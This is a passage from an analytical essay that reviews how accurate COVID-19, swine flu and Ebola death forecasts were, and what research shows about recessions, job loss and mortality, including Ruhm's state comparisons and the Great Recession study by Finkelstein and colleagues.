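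Cramer and colleagues scored each forecast with the weighted interval score, which penalises intervals for being wide and for missing the observed number, so lower scores are better. They compared the models with a baseline that predicted next week's deaths would equal last week's. Nine of the other 27 models did no better than the baseline. The Hub's ensemble, which combined all the eligible forecasts, scored 39% lower than the baseline, and no single model did better than the ensemble.

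A 95% interval should contain the observed number of deaths 95% of the time. The ensemble's intervals did so 90% of the time, compared with 59% for IHME's later model and less than 35% for some individual models. Most teams were therefore too confident in their forecasts, and combining the forecasts corrected much of this.

The ensemble was least reliable during waves, when it tended to forecast too few deaths as a wave grew and too many as it shrank. In some of the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, such as North Dakota's in late 2020, its 95% intervals contained the actual number of deaths less than 80% of the time. Errors were also larger for forecasts further ahead. Four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts, and for the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times the one-week level. Much of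 this error came from failing to allow for new waves.

The direction of the bias depends on the model, so scaling all epidemic forecasts down, or all up, would not have corrected them in general. Sudhakar and colleagues examined forecasts for the Austin area from a University of Texas model that simulated infection. It overestimated the number of hospital and intensive care patients, especially during surges and when forecasting 15 to 20 days ahead. It also tended to overestimate deaths, but less strongly.

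*Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared seven models that covered many countries. For forecasts made in October 2020, the median error in total deaths was 1.0% after one week and 26.9% after twelve weeks. Friedman and colleagues belonged to the forecasting team at IHME, whose model was among the most accurate at twelve weeks, but they published their data and code so others could check the result.

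Friedman and colleagues' measure makes the models look better at predicting new deaths than they were, because total deaths include those from before the forecast. Suppose a country has had 100,000 deaths and another 50,000 people die over the next twelve weeks. A forecast of only 10,000 more deaths would miss 80% of the new ones, but its error in the total would be 27%. Friedman and colleagues also tested whether models could predict when daily deaths would peak, and found a median error of 29 days for forecasts made eight weeks ahead.

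### Scenarios when their assumptions came true

A scenario projection can be wrong because its assumptions turn out wrong or because the model is inaccurate even when they hold. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub made it possible to separate these two sources of error. Between February 2021 and November 2022 it published 14 rounds of projections, most with four scenarios built from two uncertain conditions. One round might combine high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less contagious variant. Four to nine teams projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths for each scenario, three months to a year ahead.

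Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) first checked the scenarios' assumptions in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. They had enough data to assess 19 of the 28 conditions, and for 14 of these the actual value fell between the high and low values. They could not check the assumptions about restrictions and distancing, which matter most for the argument of 2020. Unanticipated new variants made half of the rounds obsolete, after an average of 22 weeks. The Hub cancelled one further round because Omicron arrived before its release.

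Howerton and colleagues then looked only at the weeks and scenarios closest to what happened. Even in these, the Hub's combined 95% intervals contained the observed deaths only 78% of the time, and a typical individual model's intervals only 42% of the time. The combined projection had 58% less error for deaths than assuming that nothing would change. Its error was about twice that of the Forecast Hub's four-week forecasts, though those used more recent data.

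The projections were also poor at predicting turning points. Across cases, admissions and deaths, they identified the direction of the trend 43% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. When the numbers were rising, they projected a rise only 24% of the time. They performed worst during the Delta wave of 2021, although the range they assumed for Delta's contagiousness was correct. Howerton and colleagues suggest this was because vaccine protection faded faster than expected and people had relaxed during a quiet early summer.

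Projections for the first Omicron wave were much more accurate, following it well for three months. Conditions were about as favourable as modellers can hope for. Data from South Africa had already shown roughly what the variant could do, people's behaviour was fairly stable, and the outcome was only weeks away. In March 2020, modellers had less evidence from other countries and had to project further ahead.

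### Sweden in the spring of 2020

Sweden provides an unusually direct test of a long-range estimate. One team adapted the Imperial model to the country and predicted a median of 96,000 deaths (interval 52,000 to 183,000) by 1 July 2020 under the strategy Sweden was then following. Sweden did not impose a national lockdown, so the policy assumed in this estimate was much closer to what happened than the one assumed in the British estimate of 510,000 deaths.

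By the end of the week of 1 July, Sweden had recorded 5,689 deaths, according to *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work*. The prediction was 17 times that number, and even the bottom of its interval was nine times that number. By February 2022, when Sweden lifted almost all its remaining restrictions, 15,883 people had died. The same team had expected demand for intensive care to exceed normal capacity more than 40-fold in May. But *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that at least a fifth of intensive care capacity was free at the peak.

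Most of this error came from overestimating the share of people infected, not from the infection fatality rate (IFR). In a country of 10.3 million people, 96,000 deaths is 0.93% of the population. With an IFR of 1%, almost everyone would have had to catch the virus by July. But only about 11% of people in the Stockholm region, which the first wave hit hard, had caught it by the end of that wave. People in Sweden cut their contacts substantially without a lockdown, and the prediction evidently allowed for far too little of this.

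Another Swedish model did much better. *COVID-19 healthcare demand and mortality in Sweden* presents five scenarios, from no measures to several degrees of distancing, and one agreed well with Stockholm's deaths up to the end of May. But picking the scenario that fits is easier than predicting deaths. That scenario implies an IFR of 0.34% for Sweden, while the antibody studies by Ioannidis and by Brazeau and colleagues estimated it at 0.71% and 1.02%, respectively. A model with too low an IFR can still get deaths right if it overestimates infections.

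In *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021) simulated the first month of the Dutch epidemic with 432 combinations of four inputs: the chance of developing symptoms, the risk of death, the chance of becoming immune, and the chance of passing on the virus. Several combinations produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive care admissions but very different numbers of people infected or immune. Future deaths depend on how many people can still catch the virus, so matching past deaths doesn't show that a model can predict future ones.

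### Influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

Like COVID-19, swine flu killed far fewer people than a published worst case. In July 2009, British officials planned for up to 65,000 deaths. They assumed that 30% of people would fall ill and that up to 0.35% of those would die, which for 61 million people gives about 64,000. By March 2010, 457 people had died, according to the official review led by Deirdre Hine, so the worst case was about 140 times the actual number.

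Most of the early data came from people ill enough to see a doctor, so the risk of death looked greater than it was. In December 2009, England's chief medical officer, Liam Donaldson, and his colleagues estimated the risk at 0.026% of people with symptoms, about a thirteenth of the worst-case value. The remaining tenfold gap means that far fewer than 30% of people fell ill. Officials had already cut the worst case to 19,000 deaths in September and 1,000 in October. A high early estimate does less harm if planners revise it quickly, but officials had made decisions about vaccines and antiviral drugs before these revisions.

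The CDC's Ebola projection of September 2014 is closer to the uncontrolled scenario in Report 9, because it assumed no further intervention and no change in behaviour. It projected 550,000 cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after adjusting for unreported cases. By that date the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases.

The CDC had also published a second scenario, in which the epidemic would be nearly over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were in treatment centres or other settings where they were unlikely to infect anyone. This was roughly right for Liberia, which was reporting only a handful of new cases by that week, but too hopeful for Sierra Leone, which still had more than a hundred. The larger projection helped to persuade governments to send aid, so the fact that it didn't come true is weak evidence that it was wrong. Villagers had also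 begun to bury their dead more safely and avoid the sick, and the projection can't show how many cases this would have prevented without foreign help.

### Why people's reactions make long-range tolls hard to test

The assumption that nobody reacts rarely holds in a deadly epidemic, because people become more careful and governments impose restrictions as deaths rise. *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?* argues that modellers typically projected what would happen without restrictions but not with them, so nobody could test the projections once governments acted. Report 9 did model many combinations of restrictions, and Edeling's team compared two of them with recorded deaths. But the objection does apply to the report's figure of 510,000 deaths, which assumed that nobody would react.

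Some models include the reaction. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, studied one in which transmission falls when recent deaths rise and recovers when they fall. A simplified version shows how this affects the toll. Let S be the share of people still susceptible, d the daily deaths per million people, and h the number of daily deaths per million at which people halve their contacts. Each case then infects this many others:

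R = R0 × S ÷ (1 + d/h)

Deaths tend to rise while R is above one and fall while it is below one. They therefore settle near the level at which R equals one:

d = h × (R0 × S − 1)

If R0 is 2.4, h is 10 and almost everyone is still susceptible, that level is 14 deaths per million a day, or 910 a day in a country of 65 million. The level falls slowly as more people become immune. The table applies the formula to such a country over one year, with an IFR of 0.9%. It leaves out the early growth of the epidemic and any delay in people's reactions, so the figures are rough.

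| Daily deaths per million at which people halve their contacts | Share infected in the first year | Deaths in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| People never react | 88% | 515,000 |
| 20 | 50% | 290,000 |
| 10 | 36% | 210,000 |
| 5 | 22% | 130,000 |

Caution alone cuts the first-year toll by between 44% and 75%, but much of this reduction is delay. If no vaccine arrived and people kept reacting in the same way, all three cautious populations would eventually reach the herd-immunity threshold of 58%, with about 340,000 deaths, and would avoid only the deaths from infections beyond that threshold. A vaccine after a year would prevent most of the delayed deaths, so the value of caution depends heavily on when one becomes available. In reality people react late, to deaths from infections weeks earlier, which produces waves instead of a steady decline.

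In early 2020, nobody could have known which row of the table applied. To test how well researchers could work this out, Osi and Ghaffarzadegan simulated 100 epidemics with known inputs and tried to estimate those inputs from the first 60, 120 or 365 days of data. Even with accurate death counts and the right model, their estimates of how people react were systematically wrong when they had data only from the first wave. A small amount of data on people's contacts considerably improved the early estimates. In practice, researchers could use movement data from mobile phones for this.

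They also fitted a standard model, in which people never react, to the same artificial epidemics. It matched the early deaths well but made large errors after the first peak. A good fit in the first two months can therefore badly mislead modellers about the rest of the year. Including behaviour is only a limited improvement at the start of an epidemic, because people clearly do react but nobody yet knows how.

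### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's estimate

The same difficulty affects estimates made long after the event. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its Module 2 report, on political decision-making, in November 2025. It called the response of the UK's four governments "too little, too late" and found that earlier, milder measures might have shortened the lockdown of 23 March 2020 or made it unnecessary. It cited modelling in which a lockdown one week earlier, on 16 March, would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July, nearly half of the first-wave total.

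The figure matches a 2021 study by Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, who fitted a model to English data on deaths, hospital patients and antibodies. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with an interval of 15,900 to 38,400. The number of deaths avoided could therefore be from about 10,000 to 33,000, but most news reports gave only the single figure of 23,000.

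Critics of the estimate point out that many people were already staying at home before 23 March, so the lockdown may have caused less of the fall in infections. The model seems to account for some of this. If infections had still been doubling every 3.3 days, as in SPI-M-O's worst case, a week's delay would have multiplied deaths by more than four. In the study it multiplied them by 1.9, which suggests much slower growth in the final week. The model also assumes that people would have followed the same orders as closely on 16 March, when far fewer had died. Data from the actual lockdown can't show whether they would have.

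The estimate also stops on 1 July, so it leaves out any deaths that a smaller first wave would only have postponed to the autumn. The Inquiry therefore did not claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced deaths over the whole pandemic, which it said depended on many later events. An earlier lockdown would very probably have reduced deaths in the spring of 2020, because infections were still growing and each day of growth led to more deaths. The evidence that the reduction would have been near 23,000 is much weaker, and there is no comparable estimate for the pandemic as a whole.

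## Death rates where recessions hit harder

Economists estimate how a recession affects deaths by comparing death rates in good and bad years, or in places that a downturn hit hard and places it hit less. In rich countries, most such comparisons show death rates falling, typically by about 0.5% for each percentage point that unemployment rises. Deaton relied on this pattern, called procyclical mortality, when he expected total deaths to fall in 2020. Studies have found it in many countries, but the methods that show it most clearly can miss harm that a recession does to a whole country at once.

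### An old pattern and Brenner's opposite claim

William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas reported in 1922 that American death rates, except for suicide, rose when business was good and fell when it was bad. Joseph Eyer found a similar pattern in 1977 with American data going back to 1870, according to Ruhm's (2004) review of the field, *Macroeconomic Conditions, Health and Mortality*.

In the 1970s, Harvey Brenner of Johns Hopkins University argued in a series of influential studies that recessions raised total mortality, infant deaths, and deaths from heart disease, cirrhosis, suicide and homicide. He used national figures covering several decades and allowed for a delay between a downturn and any rise in deaths. Critics objected to how he chose the delays and said he changed his models between studies without justification. Researchers who corrected these problems could not reproduce his results.

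Ruhm points to a more basic problem with Brenner's data, much of which began in the 1930s. Unemployment fell enormously after the Great Depression, while better nutrition and antibiotics lowered death rates over the same decades. A model that leaves out nutrition and antibiotics will wrongly attribute the lives they saved to falling unemployment.

Any study of one country over time has this weakness, including the studies that contradict Brenner. A country has only a few recessions in several decades, and much else changes between them. Later researchers with better statistical methods mostly found that death rates fell in recessions, but one team found no effect, and another found that Swedes were more likely to die in bad times. In 1979 Stanislav Kasl, one of Brenner's critics, suggested comparing regions within a country, because recessions hit some regions earlier and harder than others.

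### Ruhm's comparison of states

Christopher Ruhm, an American economist, applied this idea in a paper published in 2000, using annual data for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1972 to 1991. In simplified form, his model is:

death rate = state level + year level + γ × unemployment rate + other factors

The state level is a fixed number for each state that accounts for lasting differences, such as those between lifestyles in Nevada and Utah. The year level is one number for the whole country each year, and it accounts for anything that changes death rates everywhere, such as a new drug. The other factors include the ages of a state's residents. The coefficient γ measures how a state's death rate changes, relative to the rest of the country, when its unemployment rate changes.

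Suppose unemployment rises from 5% to 8% in one state and stays at 5% in another. The death rate falls from 900 to 877 per 100,000 people in the first state, or 2.6%, and from 800 to 792 in the second, or 1.0%. The first state always had a higher death rate, so the method compares only the percentage changes. Subtracting 1.0% for the national trend leaves a fall of 1.6% associated with the three-point rise in unemployment, or about 0.5% per point.

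According to the summary in Ruhm (2003), Ruhm found that when unemployment fell by one percentage point, deaths from all causes rose by 0.5%, motor vehicle deaths by 3.0%, deaths from influenza and pneumonia by 0.7%, and deaths from heart and circulatory disease by 0.4%. Suicides fell. The United States had about 2.4 million deaths a year in the mid-2000s, so a 0.5% rise would be about 12,000 more deaths a year. An earlier version of the paper, Ruhm (1996), *Are Recessions Good For Your Health?*, reported larger percentage changes in deaths among people aged 20 to 44 than among older people.

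Other economists soon applied the same design elsewhere. Most estimated that total deaths fell by 0.3% to 0.5% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, though a German study estimated 1.1%. *The long-term effect of the Great Recession on European mortality* lists similar findings for Norway, Japan, Canada, and England and Wales, but not for France. *Business cycle and mortality in Spain* (Cervini-Plá and Vall-Castelló, 2021) reports the same pattern in Spanish provinces between 1999 and 2016, a period with an extreme boom and slump.

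One European study got the opposite result, but its model held smoking, drinking and sometimes pollution constant. If recessions save lives partly by reducing these, holding them constant removes part of the effect the study was meant to measure.

### Why a weaker economy might save lives

Traffic is the simplest explanation for the fall in deaths. People drive less in a recession, and the studies Ruhm reviewed found 1% to 3% fewer road deaths for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. But road deaths are a small share of all deaths, so they can't explain most of the fall.

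Ruhm suspected that work was part of the explanation. In a boom, people work longer hours, sleep less and have less time to exercise or cook. Building firms and factories, where accidents are common, speed up and hire inexperienced staff. When the economy weakens, severe obesity, smoking and heavy drinking decline, although people also see doctors less often. Such changes can quickly affect the risk of a heart attack. In the 20 largest states between 1979 and 1998, heart-attack deaths rose by 1.3% for each one-percentage-point fall in unemployment, according to Ruhm (2006), *A Healthy Economy Can Break Your Heart*.

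One American study in Ruhm's review found that permanent increases in income went with lower mortality and temporary ones with higher mortality, so lower death rates during recessions do not imply that poverty is good for health. A temporary boom mostly means more work with the same equipment, whereas lasting growth comes from better technology and more capital. A recession that left a country permanently poorer could therefore reduce deaths at first and increase them later.

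### The Great Recession in 741 local areas

The fullest study of a single downturn is *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025). American unemployment rose by 4.6 percentage points between 2007 and 2009. The researchers divided the country into 741 commuting zones, groups of counties that roughly match local labour markets. Unemployment rose by an average of 2.9 points in the least affected quarter of zones and 6.7 points in the worst-hit quarter, which included much of Florida, Nevada and Michigan.

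Ruhm had related each year's deaths to the same year's unemployment. Finkelstein and colleagues instead used one measure for each zone, its rise in unemployment from 2007 to 2009, and tracked the zone's death rate every year from 2003 to 2016. They could therefore see whether an effect grew, faded or arrived late. They adjusted death rates for age so that population ageing would not be mistaken for worsening health.

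In 2007–2009, a zone's death rate fell by 0.50% for each extra percentage point of unemployment (95% interval 0.21% to 0.79%). Unemployment rose by 4.6 points nationally, and a rise that large would imply a 2.3% fall in the death rate, about as much as American death rates normally improve in two years. With 2.4 million deaths a year, that would mean roughly 55,000 fewer deaths (interval about 23,000 to 88,000).

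Finkelstein and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted at least ten years. For 2010–2016 the central estimate was slightly larger, a fall of 0.58%, but the interval ran from a fall of 1.25% to a rise of 0.09%. The data therefore fit a lasting benefit best, but do not rule out that it had disappeared by then. Their estimate that one in 25 people aged 55 gained an extra year of life depends on the effect lasting.

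Death rates fell by similar percentages at all adult ages. Because most people who die are old, about three-quarters of the averted deaths were among people aged 65 and over. Using health records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, the team estimated that people who survived because of the recession had a remaining life expectancy only 6% below that of others who died at the same age, a difference that could be due to chance. So the survivors weren't mainly people with only weeks to live.

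The death rate among people with no education beyond high school fell by 0.80% per point in 2007–2009, while the rate among people with more education did not change. The difference between these changes could be due to chance in those first three years, but not over the whole period to 2016.

Heart and circulatory disease accounted for nearly half of the averted deaths. Cancer deaths barely changed, with an estimate of 0.02% and an interval of about 0.2 percentage points on either side. A recession should have little immediate effect on cancer, so a large fall in cancer deaths would have suggested that something else was lowering death rates in the harder-hit zones, or that the population figures were wrong.

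Between 2003 and 2006, before the recession, death rates in the harder-hit zones crept up relative to the others. Finkelstein and colleagues think their estimate may be too small, because this rise could have continued without the recession. But those zones had also been going through an unusual boom. If the boom temporarily raised deaths, mortality would still be procyclical, but some of the 2.3% fall would be a return to normal after the boom.

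The team also calculated how much the averted deaths offset the economic harm. When their model left out mortality, a typical 45-year-old would give up 2.0% of yearly consumption for life to avoid all future recessions. Including the averted deaths lowered this to 0.9%, a result that depends on valuing a year of life at $250,000. In March 2026, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues (2026) published a correction to an approximation formula in this part of the paper. The error did not affect the welfare calculations, and the mortality estimates did not use the formula.

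### Cleaner air and rival explanations

Better habits among workers can't explain much of this fall in deaths. Most of the averted deaths were among older people, whose incomes barely changed in the local slump. Deaths also fell immediately, whereas quitting smoking takes years to have most of its effect. Surveys showed no significant change in smoking, drinking or exercise, though they were too imprecise to rule out sizeable improvements.

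Finkelstein and colleagues' findings also count against Deaton's explanation that care homes find staff more easily in a recession. An earlier study of American states had found that care-home employment rose by 3% for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, but Finkelstein and colleagues found no increase in staffing during the Great Recession. Death rates fell by the same 0.5% per point among older people who had recently been in a nursing home and those who had not.

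They found more support for air pollution as an explanation. Factories, power stations and vehicles emit fine particles (PM2.5) that pass through the lungs into the bloodstream and can damage the heart. Each percentage-point rise in unemployment reduced the concentration of these particles by about 1.7% of its 2006 average. The reduction lasted from 2007 to 2016, as the fall in deaths seems to have done.

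The share of averted deaths that cleaner air explains is much less certain. The team made three calculations:

| Method | Share of the fall in deaths explained | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Apply an earlier estimate of how one day's pollution affects deaths among older people | 17% to 35% | Assumes that a year of exposure does 365 times the harm of a day |
| Compare counties with similar job losses but different changes in pollution | About 20% | Errors in measuring pollution make its role look too small |
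| Use only the pollution changes linked to job losses in upwind counties | Potentially all | Assumes that job losses upwind affect local deaths only through the air |

The paper's summary, "at least 20 percent and potentially all", fits the last two calculations, but the first goes slightly lower, to about a sixth. With a range this wide, the cause of the fall in deaths is much less certain than the fall itself. That makes it harder to predict deaths in other recessions. If most of the benefit comes from cleaner air, a slump in offices and shops will probably save fewer lives than one that shuts down coal-fired industry.

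### What experts expected

Before publishing, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues asked other researchers to predict their results (working paper, 2024). They emailed 737 economists from a leading American research network in the spring of 2023, and invited others through Twitter and a prediction website. They kept 354 of the 380 responses, excluding people who gave no direction or already knew the results. More than half of the remaining respondents were health economists.

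Half of the economists surveyed predicted that the Great Recession had raised the American death rate, and only 27% that it had lowered it. Of the 317 who gave a number, 93% predicted a less favourable effect than the estimated 2.3% fall, and 82% predicted a less favourable effect than a fall of about 1%, the upper end of the estimate's 95% interval. Macroeconomists were more likely than health economists to expect a rise.

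The survey shows that experts agreed little on the direction of the effect, even after two decades of research on procyclical mortality. It does not show that most of them were wrong, because the question was about the recession's effect on deaths in the whole country, while the study measured how much better the harder-hit places did than the rest. Someone who believed that the recession had harmed health everywhere could accept the local estimate and still predict a rise in deaths nationwide.

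### Effects on the whole country

This gap is the most serious limitation of comparing places. Suppose that fear and lost savings raised death rates by 3% everywhere, while each point of local unemployment lowered them by 0.5%. Death rates would then rise by 1.6% in a zone where unemployment rose by 2.9 points and fall by 0.4% in one where it rose by 6.7 points. Researchers comparing the two zones would correctly find a 0.5% fall per point of unemployment, but in an average zone, with 4.6 extra points, death rates would still rise by 0.7%. Ruhm's method has the same limitation, because the year level absorbs anything that affects every state at once.

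Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the long-term decline in American death rates slowed after the recession, which could reflect either a nationwide effect or slower medical progress. To partly address the problem, they compared national unemployment with national deaths from 1969 to 2019 and found an even stronger fall in deaths when unemployment was high. Ruhm (2015), in *Health Effects of Economic Crises*, estimated that severe national recessions lowered mortality about twice as much as the rise in unemployment alone would predict.

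Both replies again rely on a few national recessions, so they share some of the weakness that undermined Brenner's work. A European study that Finkelstein and colleagues cite compared whole countries and found that life expectancy rose more in those the 2008 crisis hit harder than in those that escaped it. That comparison would detect the effects of despair or lost savings across a country, but not those of a shock common to all of Europe. Together, these results make a large hidden rise in deaths during the Great Recession unlikely, but they leave the total effect less certain than the local one.

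### A link that weakened before 2008

In *Recessions, Healthy No More?*, Ruhm (2013) extended the American data to cover 1976 to 2009 and found that total mortality had gone from strongly procyclical to almost unrelated to the economy. Deaths from heart disease and transport accidents still fell in bad times, but trends in other causes offset those declines. Ruhm also warned that estimates from periods shorter than 15 or 20 years were unreliable.

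The study of the Great Recession covers only 14 years, although it relies on one large shock rather than ordinary economic fluctuations. This difference in method may explain part of the disagreement. If deaths stay low for years after unemployment has recovered, a model that relates each year's deaths to the same year's unemployment can understate the effect. More generous unemployment or disability benefits could also raise unemployment while improving health, which would distort the older method more. But nobody has shown that these differences account for the whole change. The effect may vary from one period to another, in which case 0.5% per point may not predict the effect of the next recession well.

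### People who move away

Local death rates can also mislead because recessions change where people live. Suppose a district has 100,000 residents and 1,000 deaths a year. If 5,000 people move away, 20 of whom would have died that year, the district records only 980 deaths. Statisticians who still use the old population figure will report a 2% fall in the death rate, although nobody's risk of dying has changed.

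Arthi, Beach and Hanlon studied the cotton famine of the 1860s, when the American Civil War cut off cotton supplies to English textile mills. They linked individuals' records and found that mortality rose in the cotton districts, and that ignoring migration would have given markedly different estimates. Dupraz (2023), in *Recession, Mortality, and Migration Bias*, reproduced these results from their data and found that they held up under other reasonable analytical choices.

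Finkelstein and colleagues tested for the same bias with Medicare records, which follow people when they move. They assigned 6.6 million people who were 65 or older in 2003 to the place where they lived that year, before the recession could have influenced that choice. They then adjusted for later moves to places that the recession hit more or less hard. The table gives the change in the death rate for each percentage-point rise in unemployment, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

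| Group and method | 2007–2009 | 2010–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| All ages, by place of death records | −0.50% (−0.79 to −0.21) | −0.58% (−1.25 to +0.09) |
| Medicare group, by current home | −0.51% (−0.83 to −0.20) | −0.53% (−1.01 to −0.06) |
| Medicare group, corrected for moves | −0.37% (−0.69 to −0.05) | −0.33% (−0.82 to +0.17) |

The correction lowers the short-term estimate by more than a quarter, to 0.37% per point of unemployment, though the difference could be due to chance. With a 4.6-point rise in unemployment, deaths would fall by 1.7% instead of 2.3%. Deaths still fall, so migration does not explain the whole finding, at least among older people. The corrected estimate for 2010–2016 is weaker, which makes it less certain that the benefit lasts ten years. No similar test covers younger people, who are more likely to move for work.

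### Very large recessions

Cutler, Huang and Lleras-Muney studied almost three dozen countries over 200 years and concluded that small recessions lower mortality while large ones raise it. This would matter for 2020, when output fell faster than in any recent downturn. Hunger is one plausible reason large recessions would raise mortality. *Is there a link between all-cause mortality and economic fluctuations?*, a study of 21 countries, notes that downturns in past centuries caused severe malnutrition and starvation.

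Finkelstein and colleagues found no sign of such a reversal. For each point that unemployment rose, deaths fell by a similar amount in zones with above-average and below-average shocks. But their data only allow a test within the range of the Great Recession, not for rises in unemployment of 15 or 20 points.

Doerr and Hofmann studied 180 countries over six decades and found that recessions were associated with higher mortality. *Income, health, and spurious cointegration* (2024) attributes this result to the former Soviet bloc, where death rates rose sharply in the early 1990s amid social chaos. The criticism is reasonable if the goal is to estimate the effect of an ordinary recession. But output in those countries collapsed, so dismissing them as exceptions also removes some of the most relevant evidence on very deep slumps.

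### Which jobs disappear

The type of job lost may matter as much as the number. In *Trading Goods for Lives*, Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi (2026) studied the North American Free Trade Agreement of 1994, which exposed some American areas to more competition from Mexican imports. In an area with average exposure, the annual death rate was 0.68% higher over the next 15 years, with an interval of about 0.3% to 1.1%. Deaths rose in all broad groups, especially among working-age men.

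Two members of the team that found fewer deaths in the Great Recession thus found more deaths after another kind of local slump. When Finkelstein and colleagues extended their analysis to other downturns, they found that losses of manufacturing jobs raised local mortality while losses of other jobs lowered it. A one-percentage-point rise in unemployment can therefore raise or lower deaths depending on which industries shrink, so it is risky to apply an estimate from one recession to another with a different mix of job losses.

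The local results also provide little evidence about the people who lose their jobs. These people may die at higher rates while cleaner air and lighter traffic prevent more deaths among their neighbours, so a recession can cause some deaths even when total deaths fall.

### How suicides can rise while total deaths fall

Suicides are the clearest example of this. They were the exception in both Ogburn and Thomas's work and Ruhm's. The American suicide rate reached a record of more than 22 per 100,000 people during the Great Depression, according to The Society Pages. *Suicide rate in work force tied to economy, study shows*, in Maclean's, describes a government study of the years from 1928 to 2007. The study found that suicides among young and middle-aged adults rose in bad economic times and fell in good ones, and that the rate increased by 3% in the 2001 recession.

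The table applies Ruhm's estimates for other causes to a country with 2.4 million deaths a year, roughly the American figure in 2006. For suicide, it uses the effect seen in the whole 2001 recession as the effect of a one-point rise in unemployment, which is probably an overestimate.

| Cause | Deaths in a normal year | Change per point of unemployment | Change in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart and circulatory disease | 820,000 | −0.4% | −3,300 |
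| Motor vehicle accidents | 45,000 | −3.0% | −1,350 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 50,000 | −0.7% | −350 |
| Suicide | 33,000 | +3.0% | +1,000 |
| These four together | 948,000 | −0.4% | −4,000 |

A small percentage fall in heart disease deaths outweighs a much larger percentage rise in suicides, because heart disease kills about 25 times as many people. Ruhm's estimate for all causes implies about 12,000 fewer deaths, since deaths from other causes fell too. For total deaths to rise, suicides would have to increase by about 40% for every percentage-point rise in unemployment. The 4,750 suicides that the Bristol researchers cited for the 2007–2010 recession are also far fewer than the 55,000 deaths a year that Finkelstein and colleagues' estimate implies were averted.

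Counting years of life instead of deaths lowers the ratio from 13 to one to less than four to one, if each suicide takes away 35 years and each averted death saves ten. On those assumptions, 1,000 suicides account for 35,000 life-years lost, and the 13,000 other deaths averted save 130,000.

Studies disagree even on whether suicides rise or fall in recessions. Ruhm's review includes a German study in which suicides fell when unemployment rose. In the Great Recession, American suicides fell modestly in the harder-hit zones relative to the others, and by 2010–2016 the relative fall had reached 1.7% for each point of unemployment. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that cleaner air may have contributed, since other research links fine particles to worse mental health. But their comparison between zones would not detect a nationwide rise in suicides, so it does not contradict the estimate of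 4,750.

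## Deaths after job loss, poor career starts and downturns in poor countries

Researchers who follow individual workers rather than whole populations mostly find that men who lose their jobs die at higher rates than similar men who stay in work. In poorer countries, deaths in the wider population also tend to rise when the economy shrinks. These findings differ from the fall in deaths during rich countries' recessions partly because they concern different people and often much longer periods.

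### Pennsylvania men who lost steady jobs

Illness can make people lose their jobs, so a high death rate among the unemployed does not show that unemployment caused the deaths. Researchers therefore look for job losses that have little to do with the worker, such as those in a mass layoff. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) used this approach with the records of 21,573 men in Pennsylvania who had each stayed with one employer from 1974 to 1979. (Von Wachter is the economist who spoke in 2020 of "uncertain death in the long run".) Of these men, 7,256 were displaced, meaning that between 1980 and 1986 they left a firm whose workforce fell at least 30% below its earlier peak. The table gives annual deaths per 1,000 men.

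| Period | Not displaced | Displaced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1993 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 40% |
| 1994–1999 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 15% |
| 2000–2006 | 10.3 | 11.9 | 16% |

Sullivan and von Wachter then adjusted for age and earlier earnings. In the first years after a layoff, displaced men's death rates were 50% to 100% higher than expected, and 20 years later they were still 10% to 15% higher. Over the whole period from 1980 to 2006, the increase averaged about 17%, and the published standard error implies an interval of 10% to 24%. If the increase lasts for life, a man displaced at 40 loses 1.0 to 1.5 years of life. Men who lost their jobs close to retirement had almost no long-run increase in death rates.

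A firm might still choose its least healthy workers when it cuts jobs. To test for this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared all the men at the shrinking firms, including those who stayed, with men at stable firms. About 30% of the men at the shrinking firms had lost their jobs in the layoffs, so they divided the difference in death rates by 0.3 and got an effect of similar size. They also left out men who died in the year of the layoff, because they could not tell from the records whether a man had lost his job before he died. Leaving these men out probably makes their average estimate slightly too low.

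It is less clear how far the result applies to other workers. Pennsylvania's steel industry was collapsing, and the displaced men's earnings fell by about 40% in the first year and were still 15% lower after 11 years. Sullivan and von Wachter acknowledge that their figures may overstate the average effect of displacement. *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf, 2025) found that in Sweden, only workers displaced in mass layoffs had permanent earnings losses, while the earnings of those who lost their jobs in smaller layoffs fully recovered. If health follows earnings, studies of mass layoffs exaggerate the harm of ordinary job loss.

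### Job loss in other countries

European results are mixed. According to Sullivan and von Wachter's review, a Swedish study found higher mortality among men for up to four years after their workplace closed, but a Finnish study found no effect. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2018) reports that when a Dutch firm closed, its older male workers' chance of dying within five years rose by 0.60 percentage points. The gap between the groups in the first period of the Pennsylvania table is similar, at about 0.7 points over five years, but the Dutch men were older and already had a higher risk of dying, so their proportional increase was smaller.

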